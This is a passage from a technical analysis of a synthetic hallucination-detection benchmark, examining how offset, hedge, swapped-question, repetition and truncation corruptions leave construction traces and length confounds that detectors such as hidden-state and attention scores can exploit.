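Random offsets also leave a *construction trace*, a feature of the text that results from how an example was made and can be used to predict its label without checking whether it is true. A product is odd only when both factors are odd, so exactly a quarter of the 400 correct products are odd. A level 1 offset is odd in 10 of 18 cases, and after it is added, about 53% of the wrong answers are odd. A rule that flags every odd number would score an AUROC of 0.64 without doing any multiplication.

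Using the whole last digit is better still. Correct products end in 0 in 27% of cases, and level 1 errors in only 8%. Suppose a rule treats answers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 as the most suspect, followed by those ending in 5, then those ending in 2, 4, 6 or 8, and finally those ending in 0. Its AUROC is 0.68 at level 1 and about 0.67 at the other two levels. (These figures again assume that every offset in a range is equally likely.)

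The attention score's 0.71 at level 1 is barely above what the last digit can provide. The hidden score's 0.88 is well above that, so it must reflect something more. A benchmark builder could remove most of the last-digit clue by taking wrong answers from other questions in the grid, because their last digits would then follow almost the same pattern as those of the correct answers.

### Which digits models get wrong

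A level 1 offset changes a product by 1 to 9, so it always changes the last digit. That digit is the easiest one to compute because it depends only on the last digits of the factors. For example, 46 × 53 ends in 8 because 6 × 3 is 18.

In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply numbers with three to five digits. Both models got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy fell to about 10% in the middle of the longer products. The first digit is fairly easy because the leading digits of the factors nearly determine it, whereas a middle digit depends on several partial products and the carries between them. A level 1 offset therefore puts the error where these models seldom made one.

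Older models behaved differently. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) gave Llama 2 and Mistral two worked examples and asked for products without any intermediate steps. On two-digit factors, Llama 2-7B gave the correct first digit an average probability of 0.81 and the correct last digit only 0.52. With five-digit factors, the probability for the last digit dropped to 0.11. Training may explain much of the difference, since Deng and colleagues had trained their models on thousands of products, with spaces between the digits so that each was a separate token. How often the last digit is wrong therefore depends on the model and its training.

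*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) is the closest comparison with the benchmark. It tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplications with no working, including all 8,100 products of two-digit numbers and hence all 400 questions in the Yeats grid. One model, Qwen3.5-2B, answered 56.4% of the problems correctly and produced 3,542 wrong digits in the tens column. In 92.7% of these cases, the wrong digit and the right one were both even or both odd, compared with the 44.4% expected if wrong digits were chosen at random. For 46 × 53, which is 2438, an error of this kind would be an answer such as 2418 or 2458.

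When the same model got the last digit wrong, its digit matched the correct one in being even or odd 89.8% of the time, compared with 79.1% expected from the model's general preference for even digits. A level 1 offset preserves evenness or oddness in 8 of 18 cases (44%), the same rate as a random guess.

Not every model shows this pattern. The rate in the tens column was 69.5% for the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, and Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B were at chance. Bolton and colleagues suggest that those two models, which got 25.0% and 28.8% of answers right, may have been too inaccurate for a pattern to show. A benchmark of realistic wrong products might have to copy the errors of one model.

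Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers differed from the right ones by 1.1% on average. That is about 27 for a typical product in the Yeats grid, which falls within the level 2 offset range of 10 to 99. But nine in ten offsets in that range are not multiples of ten, so they change the last digit.

Models' addition errors also tend to change individual digits rather than shift the answer by a small amount. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, had Llama 3 8B add several numbers at once. About 80% of its errors affected a single digit, often not the last, and with seven numbers most errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. If the correct sum is 833, a model is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 834. Levy and Geva explain this with evidence that the model represents each digit separately. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic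 Errors in Language Models*, likewise found that most of Gemma 2 2B's errors on three-digit sums were in the first digit. When the correct answer is 2438, the benchmark treats 2441 as a milder error than 2638 because it is closer in value, even though 2441 has two wrong digits and 2638 has one.

### Realistic digits may not be enough

A benchmark builder could imitate natural errors more closely. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) studied the mistakes models made in step-by-step multiplication and wrote a program to imitate them. The program could add or drop a carry, replace one or two digits, or add or subtract a random number of up to 10 or up to 100. For each of 100 natural errors per model, they generated 10,000 artificial ones. At least one exactly matched the natural error in 95.3% to 99.0% of cases, depending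 on the model.

They then trained models on worked solutions containing these planted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. Gemma-3-1B recognized 83% of planted errors, but only 20% of errors made by a twin model trained on clean solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B recognized 100% of planted errors and 78% of a twin's errors, but the share it corrected fell from 99% to 40%. Often a model admitted the mistake and then repeated the wrong step.

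So even when the wrong digits are realistic, planted errors can still differ importantly from a model's own. The program planted errors at random steps, whereas a model's own errors come at steps it cannot do reliably, and the same weakness may prevent it from recognizing them. Wu and colleagues take the repeated mistakes as a sign that the model still assigns the highest probability to the wrong step. If so, the dip in perturbation normalization could well occur at the wrong answer. However, their experiment tested what models wrote after training, not the untrained statistics in the Yeats study.

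Sun and colleagues report more encouraging results. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's hidden states, on three-digit addition in Gemma 2 2B. In the later layers, the probes recovered the correct first digit of the sum with over 90% accuracy, even though half of the model's own answers were wrong. The hidden states therefore contained something close to the right answer even when the model wrote a different one. Probes trained to predict whether the model would get the first digit wrong were also over 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

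These probes read the hidden state at the equals sign, before the model has written any of its answer. An offset benchmark could not measure how well they work, because the replies ending in 2438 and 2441 share every hidden state before the number. A probe that reads the last of these states must give both replies the same score, so its AUROC would be exactly 0.5. A detector can therefore work well on natural errors and do no better than chance on planted ones, because the planted errors don't come from the model miscalculating.

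### Swapping dates, constants and names

Other builders replace the correct fact with a different one instead of adding to a number. Mir (2025), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built 1,000 pairs of true and false statements this way. In the false statements, the French Revolution begins in 1812 instead of 1789, water boils at 150°C at sea level, a triangle has four sides, and Mount Kilimanjaro replaces Mount Everest as the tallest mountain. The wrong date is 23 years too late, which would count as level 3 in the Yeats history set.

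Swapping a name is a less controlled change than adding an offset. The names "Kilimanjaro" and "Everest" differ in length and in how often people write them. The name also comes at the start of the sentence, so the swap affects the hidden states of every word after it. A detector might respond to the rarer name or to its unusual pairing with "tallest".

Mir used the pairs to develop a detector called *Layer-wise Semantic Dynamics*, which compares the hidden states at each layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with a summary vector of the statement from a separate sentence encoder. Training pulls the two together for true statements and pushes them apart for false ones. The encoder computes its vector, which Mir calls a "ground-truth embedding", from the statement being tested, whether that statement is true or false. The detector therefore learns about truth from the labels on its training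 examples.

The detector reached an AUROC of 0.96 on a mixture of these pairs and questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. It was trained on 800 examples from the mixture and validated on the other 200. Because the result covers the whole mixture, it does not show how well the detector handles swapped facts alone. The result is also hard to compare with those of Yeats and colleagues, whose statistics were not trained on such examples and so could not exploit patterns in how the builder chose the false values.

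The 2023 dialogue study by Das and colleagues had already tried to base its swaps on real mistakes. People first examined 800 replies from a GPT-2 chatbot that was supposed to draw on a database of facts. Between 21% and 37% of the replies contained a hallucination, depending on how the chatbot chose its words. The most common kind, in 9% to 16% of replies, replaced the right name with a similar one that the relevant facts did not support, such as Steven Spielberg for Christopher Nolan. A less similar name of the same type, such as Joe Biden, appeared in 3% to 10%. Names of a different type, such as Warner Bros., were rare.

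To reproduce these errors, Das and colleagues ranked possible replacements by how closely their database entries matched the original name's, and took the best or worst match. Detectors trained on the resulting replies had an AUROC of 0.93 for dissimilar names and 0.94 for names of a different type, but only 0.83 for similar names. Swapping in a similar name was the most common natural error and the hardest to detect, so a benchmark that chose names at random would have made the detectors look better than they were.

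The best detector scored 94% on *F1* on 500 examples checked by people, 300 manufactured and 200 from the chatbot. F1 combines the share of flagged replies that are false with the share of false replies that the detector flags. On two existing dialogue benchmarks, BEGIN and FaithDial, the best scores were 55% and 71%. A model trained on general data about whether one sentence follows from another scored 61% and 82% on the same benchmarks. Das and colleagues attribute the gap to the kinds of error in those benchmarks, where false replies often add unsupported material instead of replacing one name with another.

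## Hedged wording and swapped questions

Two of the five corruptions leave the correct number in the reply. Under-confidence adds a hedge before the number, as in "probably 2438", and irrelevance changes the user's question. It is debatable whether either produces an error, so a detector that does not flag these replies may be correct.

### "Not 2438" is a denial

The published AUROCs for under-confidence cover only its top level, "not":

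| Domain | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| History | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Counting | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| All three combined | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Yeats and colleagues conclude from the combined figures that the statistics respond somewhat to under-confidence. But "not 2438" falsely denies the correct answer, so the figures measure the response to negation rather than hedging. They report no separate results for the milder levels, "probably" and "maybe", but remark in the appendix that the statistics are not strongly correlated with verbal confidence.

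*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts hedges in models' explanations of their moral judgments. Its list of hedges includes "maybe" and "probably", and "not" is on a separate list of negation cues. The paper doesn't count a hedge if a negation cue appears within the three tokens before it, because the negation may have reversed the hedge's meaning.

The results are hard to interpret even as a test of negation. On multiplication, all three statistics detect "not" better than they detect a product that is wrong by hundreds, possibly because the correct replies are so alike. Every factor has two digits and every product has four, so a single extra word could shift all the scores by a similar amount and separate the altered replies from the correct ones, whatever the word meant. In history questions, event names vary in length, and the differences between questions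 could hide the same shift.

Yeats and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the builder could easily do so by replacing "not" with a word that leaves the reply true, such as "exactly". If "exactly 2438" scored as high as "not 2438", the statistic would be responding to the extra word.

Another test would fill the template's last two slots at once. A statistic that tracks truth should score the false reply "not 2438" higher than the true reply "not 2441", just as it should score "2441" higher than "2438". A statistic that responds to the word "not" would give both negated replies similar scores.

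### Is a hedge a fault?

The case for counting a hedged answer such as "probably 2438" as a failure is strongest in arithmetic, because a product has only one value and "probably" gives the user nothing except a reason to check it. In its Model Spec, a set of rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks them to be forthright about uncertainty, but also to answer plainly, without "excessive qualifications", where no valid opposing view exists. The second rule comes from a passage about opinions and moral questions, but the reasoning applies at least as well to multiplication.

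Hedging also affects whether people believe an answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research in which a hedged tone lowered readers' trust and a confident tone raised it, even for wrong answers. This loss of trust is a drawback when the answer is right.

The lost trust is useful when the answer may be wrong. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment from 2024 with 404 participants. When a system began its answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", participants were less likely to agree with it and more accurate at their task. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but...", which are the kind the template uses, had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

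Whether a hedge is a fault depends on how sure the model is. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) adopts a definition that compares each claim's *decisiveness*, which is how certain it sounds to a reader, with the model's confidence in it. A response is *faithfully hedged* if the average gap between the two is small.

Suppose readers take "probably" to mean a 75% chance. If a model is 98% confident in 2438, "probably 2438" understates its confidence by 23 points. If it is 75% confident, the hedge is accurate, and the plain reply "2438" would overstate its confidence. The Yeats dataset labels "probably 2438" a hallucination and the plain reply correct in both cases, because its labels don't depend on the model's confidence.

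Grading rules for factual questions usually ignore a hedge if the answer is right. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a widely used set of short questions graded by a language model. Its grading instructions permit hedging as long as the reply contains the full correct answer and nothing that contradicts it. *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (2025) reprints the instructions with one of their examples, in which the grader must mark a reply correct when it names Barack Obama's daughters but adds "I'm not sure and would have to double check". *LiveNewsBench* (2026), which tests how well models search for recent news, uses the same rule. A hedge doesn't rescue a wrong answer under this rule, so "probably 2441" is wrong if the correct answer is 2438.

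Others give hedging some weight, but less than correctness. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, set out how a capable scorer should rank four kinds of answer. Applied to the multiplication question, their ranking from best to worst is:

2438 ≥ probably 2438 ≥ probably 2441 ≥ 2441

A hedge makes a right answer slightly worse and a wrong answer slightly better, but every right answer still ranks above every wrong one. A benchmark with two labels cannot express this order. The Yeats dataset puts "probably 2438", which is right but hedged, in the same class as the wrong answer 2441. Its labels therefore separate the unhedged right answer from the hedged one, although the important difference is between right and wrong answers. The template could also produce "probably 2441" and so test the whole ranking, but Yeats and colleagues never combine a hedge with a wrong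 number.

### Judges that penalize doubt

Many evaluations now give a language model a question, a reference answer and a reply, and ask it to judge whether the reply is correct. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether hedges change the verdict. Its benchmark, EMBER, also starts with answers whose labels are known and changes their wording.

For the main test, the researchers took 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing had given to questions from two datasets. People had already marked these answers right or wrong. GPT-4o then wrote two new versions of each answer, one with an expression of doubt such as "I'm not sure" and one with an expression of certainty such as "very confidently". The researchers chose the expressions language models use most, in proportion to how often models use them, and people corrected any unnatural wording.

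The following table shows how often five judges agreed with the human label on GPT-4's answers, 844 of which were right and 156 wrong:

| Judge | Right answers, plain | Right answers, hedged | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
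| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

When right answers contained a hedge, Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of them, even though it had the reference answer to compare them with. GPT-4o rejected about a quarter. Most of the judges also caught more of the wrong answers when these were hedged, but this reflects a greater tendency to reject any hedged answer, not better judgment. GPT-4-turbo was the exception and became slightly more lenient. Expressions of certainty had a much smaller effect, which was also usually negative. Changing the judges' instructions reduced the problem but did not remove it.

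The penalty for hedging can reverse a comparison between two models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers lowered that to 22.8%.

Human judges did not show this bias. Nine people, in three groups of three, judged 100 plain answers, 100 confident ones and 100 hedged ones. They were 87.3% accurate on the plain and confident answers and 87.0% accurate on the hedged ones. The sample is small, but an effect like the one on Llama-3-8B would have been obvious. The study's language models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

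EMBER and the Yeats dataset hedge correct answers in nearly the same way but score the response in opposite ways. In EMBER, a judge fails if the hedge changes its verdict, whereas in the Yeats dataset, a detector fails if the hedge does not raise its score. A detector built to do well on one would therefore do badly on the other.

### Where the penalty comes from

Fein and colleagues found the same bias in *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to produce answers people prefer. They tested five reward models on questions about mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. When only the correct answer had this hedge, the reward models' accuracy at choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a plain wrong answer higher than the same answer with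 a hedge, which reverses the last two places in the ranking.

They then tried to remove the bias from inside the models. For each reward model, they took the last token's hidden state in the final layer and averaged it over many hedged answers and over the same answers without the hedge. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction **p** that represents hedging. To correct a hidden state **h**, they subtracted the part of it that lies along this direction:

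**h**′ = **h** − (**p**ᵀ**h**)**p**

The correction reduced the bias in all five models. Afterwards, each model preferred plain answers on questions where it could already distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and hedged answers on the rest.

If one direction in a model's hidden states captures much of the difference between hedged and plain wording, a detector that uses those states could respond to that direction and appear to be finding errors. Training the detector on a dataset that labels "probably 2438" a hallucination would encourage this.

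*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces the penalty to the people whose preferences train reward models. It cites evidence that human raters are biased against expressions of uncertainty and less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. The result for human judges in EMBER seems to contradict this, possibly because those judges had a reference answer. A rater without one may have to rely on how confident the answer sounds.

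The bias also appears in other settings. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had language models evaluate job interviews with identical technical content, delivered in either a hedged or a confident tone. One model, Llama 70B, rated only 2 of 11 hedged interviews as showing at least basic technical competence. *BiasReducer* (2026), which presents a method for correcting reward models, lists hedging among the features that can distort their scores.

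### Do models hedge when they are wrong?

The evidence suggests that hedges such as "probably" give a detector only a weak signal that an answer is wrong. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which models hedged little because they favored decisive, helpful-sounding answers. In one study it describes, models rated their own confidence at 94% on average, regardless of how good their explanations were.

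In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied the hedges that models produce without being asked. They gave five open models 142 factual questions, each both in full and with a key detail missing. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two of the researchers marked the answers for correctness and expressed uncertainty.

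The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. For a detector that only checks whether an answer contains a hedge, these two figures determine the AUROC. It wins a comparison when the wrong answer has a hedge and the right one does not, and ties count as half a win, which gives

0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111) / 2 = 0.57

Sadi and colleagues report 0.56 for their own three-grade scale of certainty. About three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge for a detector to find.

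Hedging also did not show when a model was guessing. The share of attempted answers that were wrong rose from 39.1% to 52.0% when questions lacked the key detail. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The study also shows how hard it is to decide what counts as a hedge. The two raters' agreement coefficient for expressed uncertainty was only 0.498 at first, but rose to 1.0 after they reread the definitions and marked the answers again. Those definitions put phrases like "I think" and "might" in the hedged category, but "likely" in the same middle category as a plain statement. "Probably" means much the same as "likely", so the mildest corruption in the Yeats dataset might not count as a hedge.

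In this study, 64.0% of the hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of the others. In the Yeats dataset, "probably" and "maybe" appear only before correct numbers. A detector that gives some weight to hedges would therefore be slightly more accurate on the real answers, but on the dataset it would flag only correct ones.

### A true reply to another question

When the benchmark builder swaps the user's question, the reply "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438" is still true because it contains the question it answers. A detector that only checks facts should accept the reply, but one that compares it with the user's request should flag it.

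Including the question in the reply also makes the failure less harmful. Someone who asked for 46 × 51 can see at once that the reply is about a different product. If the reply were only "2438", they could mistake it for the answer to their question.

The published AUROCs are all for questions from another domain:

| Domain of the reply | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
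| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| History | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| All three combined | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

On multiplication, the hidden score does slightly worse with swapped questions than with badly wrong products, where it reached 0.92. Every other figure is higher than the corresponding one for wrong numbers, with large gaps in history, counting and the combined set. Combining the domains lowers the AUROC of the hidden and attention scores only a little. On wrong numbers, the hidden score's combined AUROC was about what one would expect if domain alone decided every comparison between questions from different domains. For swapped questions, the same calculation predicts 0.65, but the actual figure is 0.94. Swapping the question must therefore change the hidden score by more than the score usually differs between domains.

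Yeats and colleagues conclude that the hidden score and the attention score respond to irrelevant replies as hallucinations. They write that matrix entropy does not, which fits poorly with its AUROC of 0.81 on the combined set. This may be because they report the best of 32 layers, which for matrix entropy was the last, layer 31. A statistic can separate two groups at that layer without showing a consistent pattern through the network.

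### The copied question

Yeats and colleagues do not discuss another possible explanation for the high scores. In the correct version, the user asks "What is 46 × 53?" and the reply repeats those words exactly. In the corrupted version, the user asks about something else, such as the Battle of Saratoga, so the reply no longer repeats the user's question. The high scores may reflect this missing repetition rather than the model's recognition that the reply is irrelevant.

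This is a conjecture, but the hidden score's best layer supports it. On multiplication and on the combined set, the hidden score does best at layer 0, the first of the 32. A token that occurs twice enters this layer as the same vector both times, and only one round of attention can make the copies differ by the end of the layer. That leaves little computation for determining what was asked and whether the reply answers it.

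The hidden score's formula is another reason to expect this, because it measures the volume enclosed by the token vectors, and near-copies enclose very little. For example, the made-up vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), which stand for two different words, have a hidden score of 1.39. If the second word nearly repeats the first, with the vectors (2, 0) and (2, 0.2), the determinant falls from 16 to 0.16 and the score drops to −0.92. A correct reply repeats the whole question, so its text contains many such near-copies and should have a low score. Swapping the user's question removes most of them and should raise the score, and Yeats and colleagues did observe a rise.

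Repetition could affect the attention score in a similar way. When a token has appeared before, the model may put some of its attention on the earlier copy, leaving less for the token itself. The correct version would then have lower self-attention and a lower score. The attention score also does best at an early layer on the combined set, layer 5, but its best layer on multiplication is 16, halfway through the network.

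The counting results fit the explanation too. The hidden score hardly distinguishes right counts from wrong ones, but it detects swapped questions with an AUROC of 0.99. A counting question can contain the same word twelve times, and a correct reply repeats the whole sequence, so swapping the question removes a lot of repetition. This evidence is inconclusive, because a question about torches and a question about a battle are also easy to tell apart by meaning.

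A program that compares the user's question character by character with the one in the reply would reach an AUROC of 1.00 at all three levels without using a language model. Checking for copied words is a valid way to check relevance in this template, but it would not work elsewhere. A good reply to "What is 46 × 53?" is often just "2438", which copies nothing from the question, so a detector that looks for copied words might flag it. The same detector might accept a reply that repeats the question and then discusses something else.

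To separate relevance from copying, a benchmark needs relevant replies without a copied question, and irrelevant replies with one. The reply can be the same in every case:

| User's question | Does "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438" answer it? | Does the reply copy its words? |
|---|---|---|
| What is 46 × 53? | Yes | Yes |
| Multiply 46 by 53. | Yes | Only the numbers |
| What is 46 × 51? | No | All but one number |
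| When was the Battle of Saratoga? | No | Hardly any |

Scores on the second and third questions would show whether a statistic responds to relevance or to copying. If it responds to relevance, the second question should score like the first and the third like the fourth. If it responds to copying, the third should score close to the first, and the second should move towards the fourth.

Half of this test already exists, because replies to questions such as 46 × 51 make up level 1 of the irrelevance corruption. Yeats and colleagues would only need to publish the AUROC for that level. They report that more severe corruptions generally produce a stronger response, but this fits both explanations, since a reply to a question from another domain is both less relevant and less similar in wording than a reply about a neighbouring product.

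The quoted question in the template keeps the reply true when the user's question is swapped, but it is also the source of the copied words. Removing it would not solve the problem. If the reply were only "The answer is 2438", swapping the user's question would make it false as well as irrelevant, so the corruption would become another way to produce a wrong number.

### Irrelevant answers in Granite Guardian

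Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) built irrelevant answers differently in *Granite Guardian*. Granite Guardian is a pair of IBM models that detect several kinds of risk in chatbot conversations, including three hallucination risks for systems that look up documents before answering. One of these, *answer relevance*, is the risk that a response fails to address what the user asked. In their example, the user asks in what month the AFL season originally began, and the chatbot answers that it now begins in February.

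Padhi and colleagues created the training examples by giving a language model a document, a question and a short correct answer from an existing dataset, then having it write four things. Their instructions illustrate these with a document about the folk singers Ewan MacColl (born James Henry Miller) and his wife, Peggy Seeger. The question is what nationality Miller's wife was.

- **A correct answer:** a sentence stating that she is American.
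- **A non-relevant answer:** she has lived in Britain for more than 30 years.
- **An incorrect answer:** she is British.
- **A non-relevant question:** what is the name of Peggy Seeger's father?

Like the reply to a swapped question in the Yeats dataset, the non-relevant answer is true but does not answer the user. Here, however, the question stays fixed and the reply changes. The new reply comes from the same document as the correct answer, is about the right person, and touches on a related subject. A detector therefore cannot rely on a lack of shared words to reject it, as it could if someone asked about a battle and was offered a product.

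Some of the copying problem remains, because the correct sentence in the example repeats the word "nationality" from the question and the non-relevant one does not. The language model wrote a new sentence, so the two answers also differ in length and phrasing. This makes the comparison less controlled than in the Yeats dataset, where the reply is identical. A reader might also infer something about the woman's nationality from where she lives, so the non-relevant sentence is closer to a partial answer than to a complete change of subject.

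The non-relevant question is closer to Yeats and colleagues' method, because only the question changes. Padhi and colleagues use it for a different risk, that the retrieved document doesn't help with the user's question. Their instructions ask for a question that *seems* relevant to the document, so the result resembles the milder levels of irrelevance in the Yeats dataset more than the level with published results.

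Granite Guardian is also a different type of detector. It receives the conversation and a definition of the risk, and is trained to answer "Yes" or "No". Its score is calculated from the probabilities of those two words. Padhi and colleagues tested it on detecting harmful content and on judging whether responses agree with a supplied document, because standards for testing the other risks were still developing. Its reported AUROC of 0.854 on hallucination benchmarks is for judging agreement with the document, so it cannot be compared with the 0.94 and 0.96 that the hidden and attention scores reached on swapped questions.

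## Repetition and truncation

The two remaining corruptions change the reply's length. Incoherence repeats the reply with conflicting numbers, and incompleteness cuts it short. These two corruptions produced the most extreme AUROCs in the dataset, but length may explain many of them.

### What each corruption does to the reply

At level 3 of incoherence, the reply makes four statements and only the last is correct. The multiplication example could become:

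> The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2441. The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2430. The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2445. The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438.

Yeats and colleagues end each incomplete reply with an end-of-text token, the marker that a model produces when it has finished writing. If their percentages refer to characters and the program rounds down, the three levels look like this:

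| Share kept | Characters | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 41 | The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438. |
| 90% | 36 | The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is |
| 80% | 32 | The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' |
| 70% | 28 | The answer to 'What is 46 × |

All three cuts remove the number, as they do when the percentages refer to words, but the 90% version ends just before it. Keeping one more character would leave "is 2", which is a wrong answer, so a program that rounded the length up would mix factual errors into the mildest level.

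### Near-perfect scores in both directions

The published AUROCs are all for level 3:

| Corruption | Domain | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherence | Multiplication | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| | History | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| | Counting | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| | All three combined | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Incompleteness | Multiplication | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
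| | History | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| | Counting | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| | All three combined | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The hidden score's AUROC of 0.00 means that it separates repeated replies from correct ones almost perfectly, but wrongly ranks the repeated ones as less suspect. Matrix entropy does the same with incomplete multiplication replies.

Yeats and colleagues write that the hidden and attention scores do not respond to incoherent replies "as hallucinations". They explain in the appendix that both scores fall sharply for incoherent replies, whereas they rise for wrong numbers.

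A single threshold on the hidden score therefore cannot catch all five types of error. On multiplication, wrong numbers, "not", swapped questions and early endings all raise the score, while repetition lowers it. A threshold low enough to flag the repeated replies would also flag nearly all the correct ones, and reversing the score would miss the other four types. The attention score has the same problem. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* treats low self-attention as the warning sign, and a detector built that way would catch the repeated replies but miss the incomplete ones.

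A detector would do better with two thresholds, because it could learn the normal range of the hidden score for correct multiplication replies and flag any reply above or below it. But the normal range differs between domains, and a correct reply of unusual length might also fall outside it.

### What length does to the three statistics

Yeats and colleagues do not discuss text length as an explanation. The account below is an inference from the formulas, and their experiment does not test it.

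As a text gets longer, the ceiling on its matrix entropy rises and its attention score tends to fall. Suppose the multiplication question has 10 tokens and the full reply has 20:

| Version | Tokens in question and reply | Highest possible matrix entropy | Attention score if every token spread its attention evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply cut to 70% | 24 | 3.18 | −2.28 |
| Correct reply | 30 | 3.40 | −2.49 |
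| Four statements | 90 | 4.50 | −3.54 |

Both columns change in the same direction as the measured scores. Repetition raises matrix entropy and lowers the attention score, and truncation does the opposite.

The hidden score falls when a text contains near-copies, because they shrink the determinant. The determinant is the product of each token's squared distance from the space spanned by the tokens before it. A near-copy lies very close to that space, so its factor is tiny. Even without copying, later tokens tend to have smaller factors than early ones because the tokens before them span more directions.

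The made-up vectors (2, 0) and (1.6, 1.2) from the earlier example show all three changes. Two extra coordinates leave room for the copies to differ slightly from the originals:

| Version | Token vectors | Hidden score | Matrix entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut short | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 1.39 | 0 |
| Complete | (2, 0, 0, 0), (1.6, 1.2, 0, 0) | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Repeated | The same two, then (2, 0, 0.2, 0), (1.6, 1.2, 0, 0.2) | −1.17 | 0.35 |

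In the complete version, the squared distances are 4 and 1.44. Each near-copy adds a factor of only 0.04, which lowers the hidden score. Removing the second token leaves only the 4, which raises the score.

Matrix entropy rises only slightly in the repeated version, although its ceiling doubles from 0.69 to 1.39. Exact copies would not raise it at all, because the eigenvalues would keep the same shares of the total. The higher ceiling allows more entropy, but entropy rises only if the copies differ, as they do in a real model, where each token's vector depends on everything before it.

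*Layer by Layer* found that in Pythia 410M, a small model, longer prompts had higher matrix entropy, while repeating tokens lowered it sharply in the middle layers. The two effects oppose each other in the incoherent replies, and the AUROC of 0.99 suggests that length has the larger effect.

### Why multiplication gives the most extreme scores

Every correct multiplication reply has 41 characters, and the token count barely varies between them. Any cut therefore makes a reply shorter than practically all the correct ones, and any repetition makes it longer. A program that only counted tokens and flagged longer texts would score 1.00 on repetition and 0.00 on truncation, nearly the same as matrix entropy. If it flagged shorter texts instead, it would match the hidden and attention scores.

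Counting questions, with 3 to 12 copies of a word, vary more in length, so an incomplete reply about twelve copies can be longer than a complete reply about three. If a counting question has 12 tokens plus one for each counted word, and the reply adds 8 tokens around the quoted question, complete texts have 38 to 56 tokens and incomplete ones about 31 to 46. A rule that flags shorter texts would have an AUROC of about 0.85. The hidden score reached 0.86 and the attention score 0.93. Other assumptions about the tokens would change the 0.85 estimate by several points, so its close match with the hidden score is partly luck.

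Length explains the matrix entropy results less well. Length alone would predict about 0.15 for incomplete counting replies, but the best layer reached 0.50. Reporting the best of 32 layers raises all such figures, and entropy also depends on content. For example, a question with twelve copies of "torch" has many tokens but little variety.

Length also explains why combining the domains hurts the detection of truncation more than that of repetition. On the combined set, the AUROCs of the hidden and attention scores for truncation fall from 0.99 to 0.83, while the AUROC of matrix entropy for repetition stays at 1.00. Cutting 30% of a reply removes only a few tokens, fewer than the typical difference between a multiplication question and a history question. With four statements, even a repeated multiplication reply is probably longer than any complete reply in the other domains.

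In *D-Score*, Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) propose instead that when a text conflicts with what the model represents internally, the hidden states carry both the claim and traces of counter-evidence, and so spread over more directions. Their detector counts the directions along which the hidden states extend nearly as far as along the main one. On a set of real model outputs with marked errors, it had an AUROC of 0.67 with Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.57 for the hidden score.

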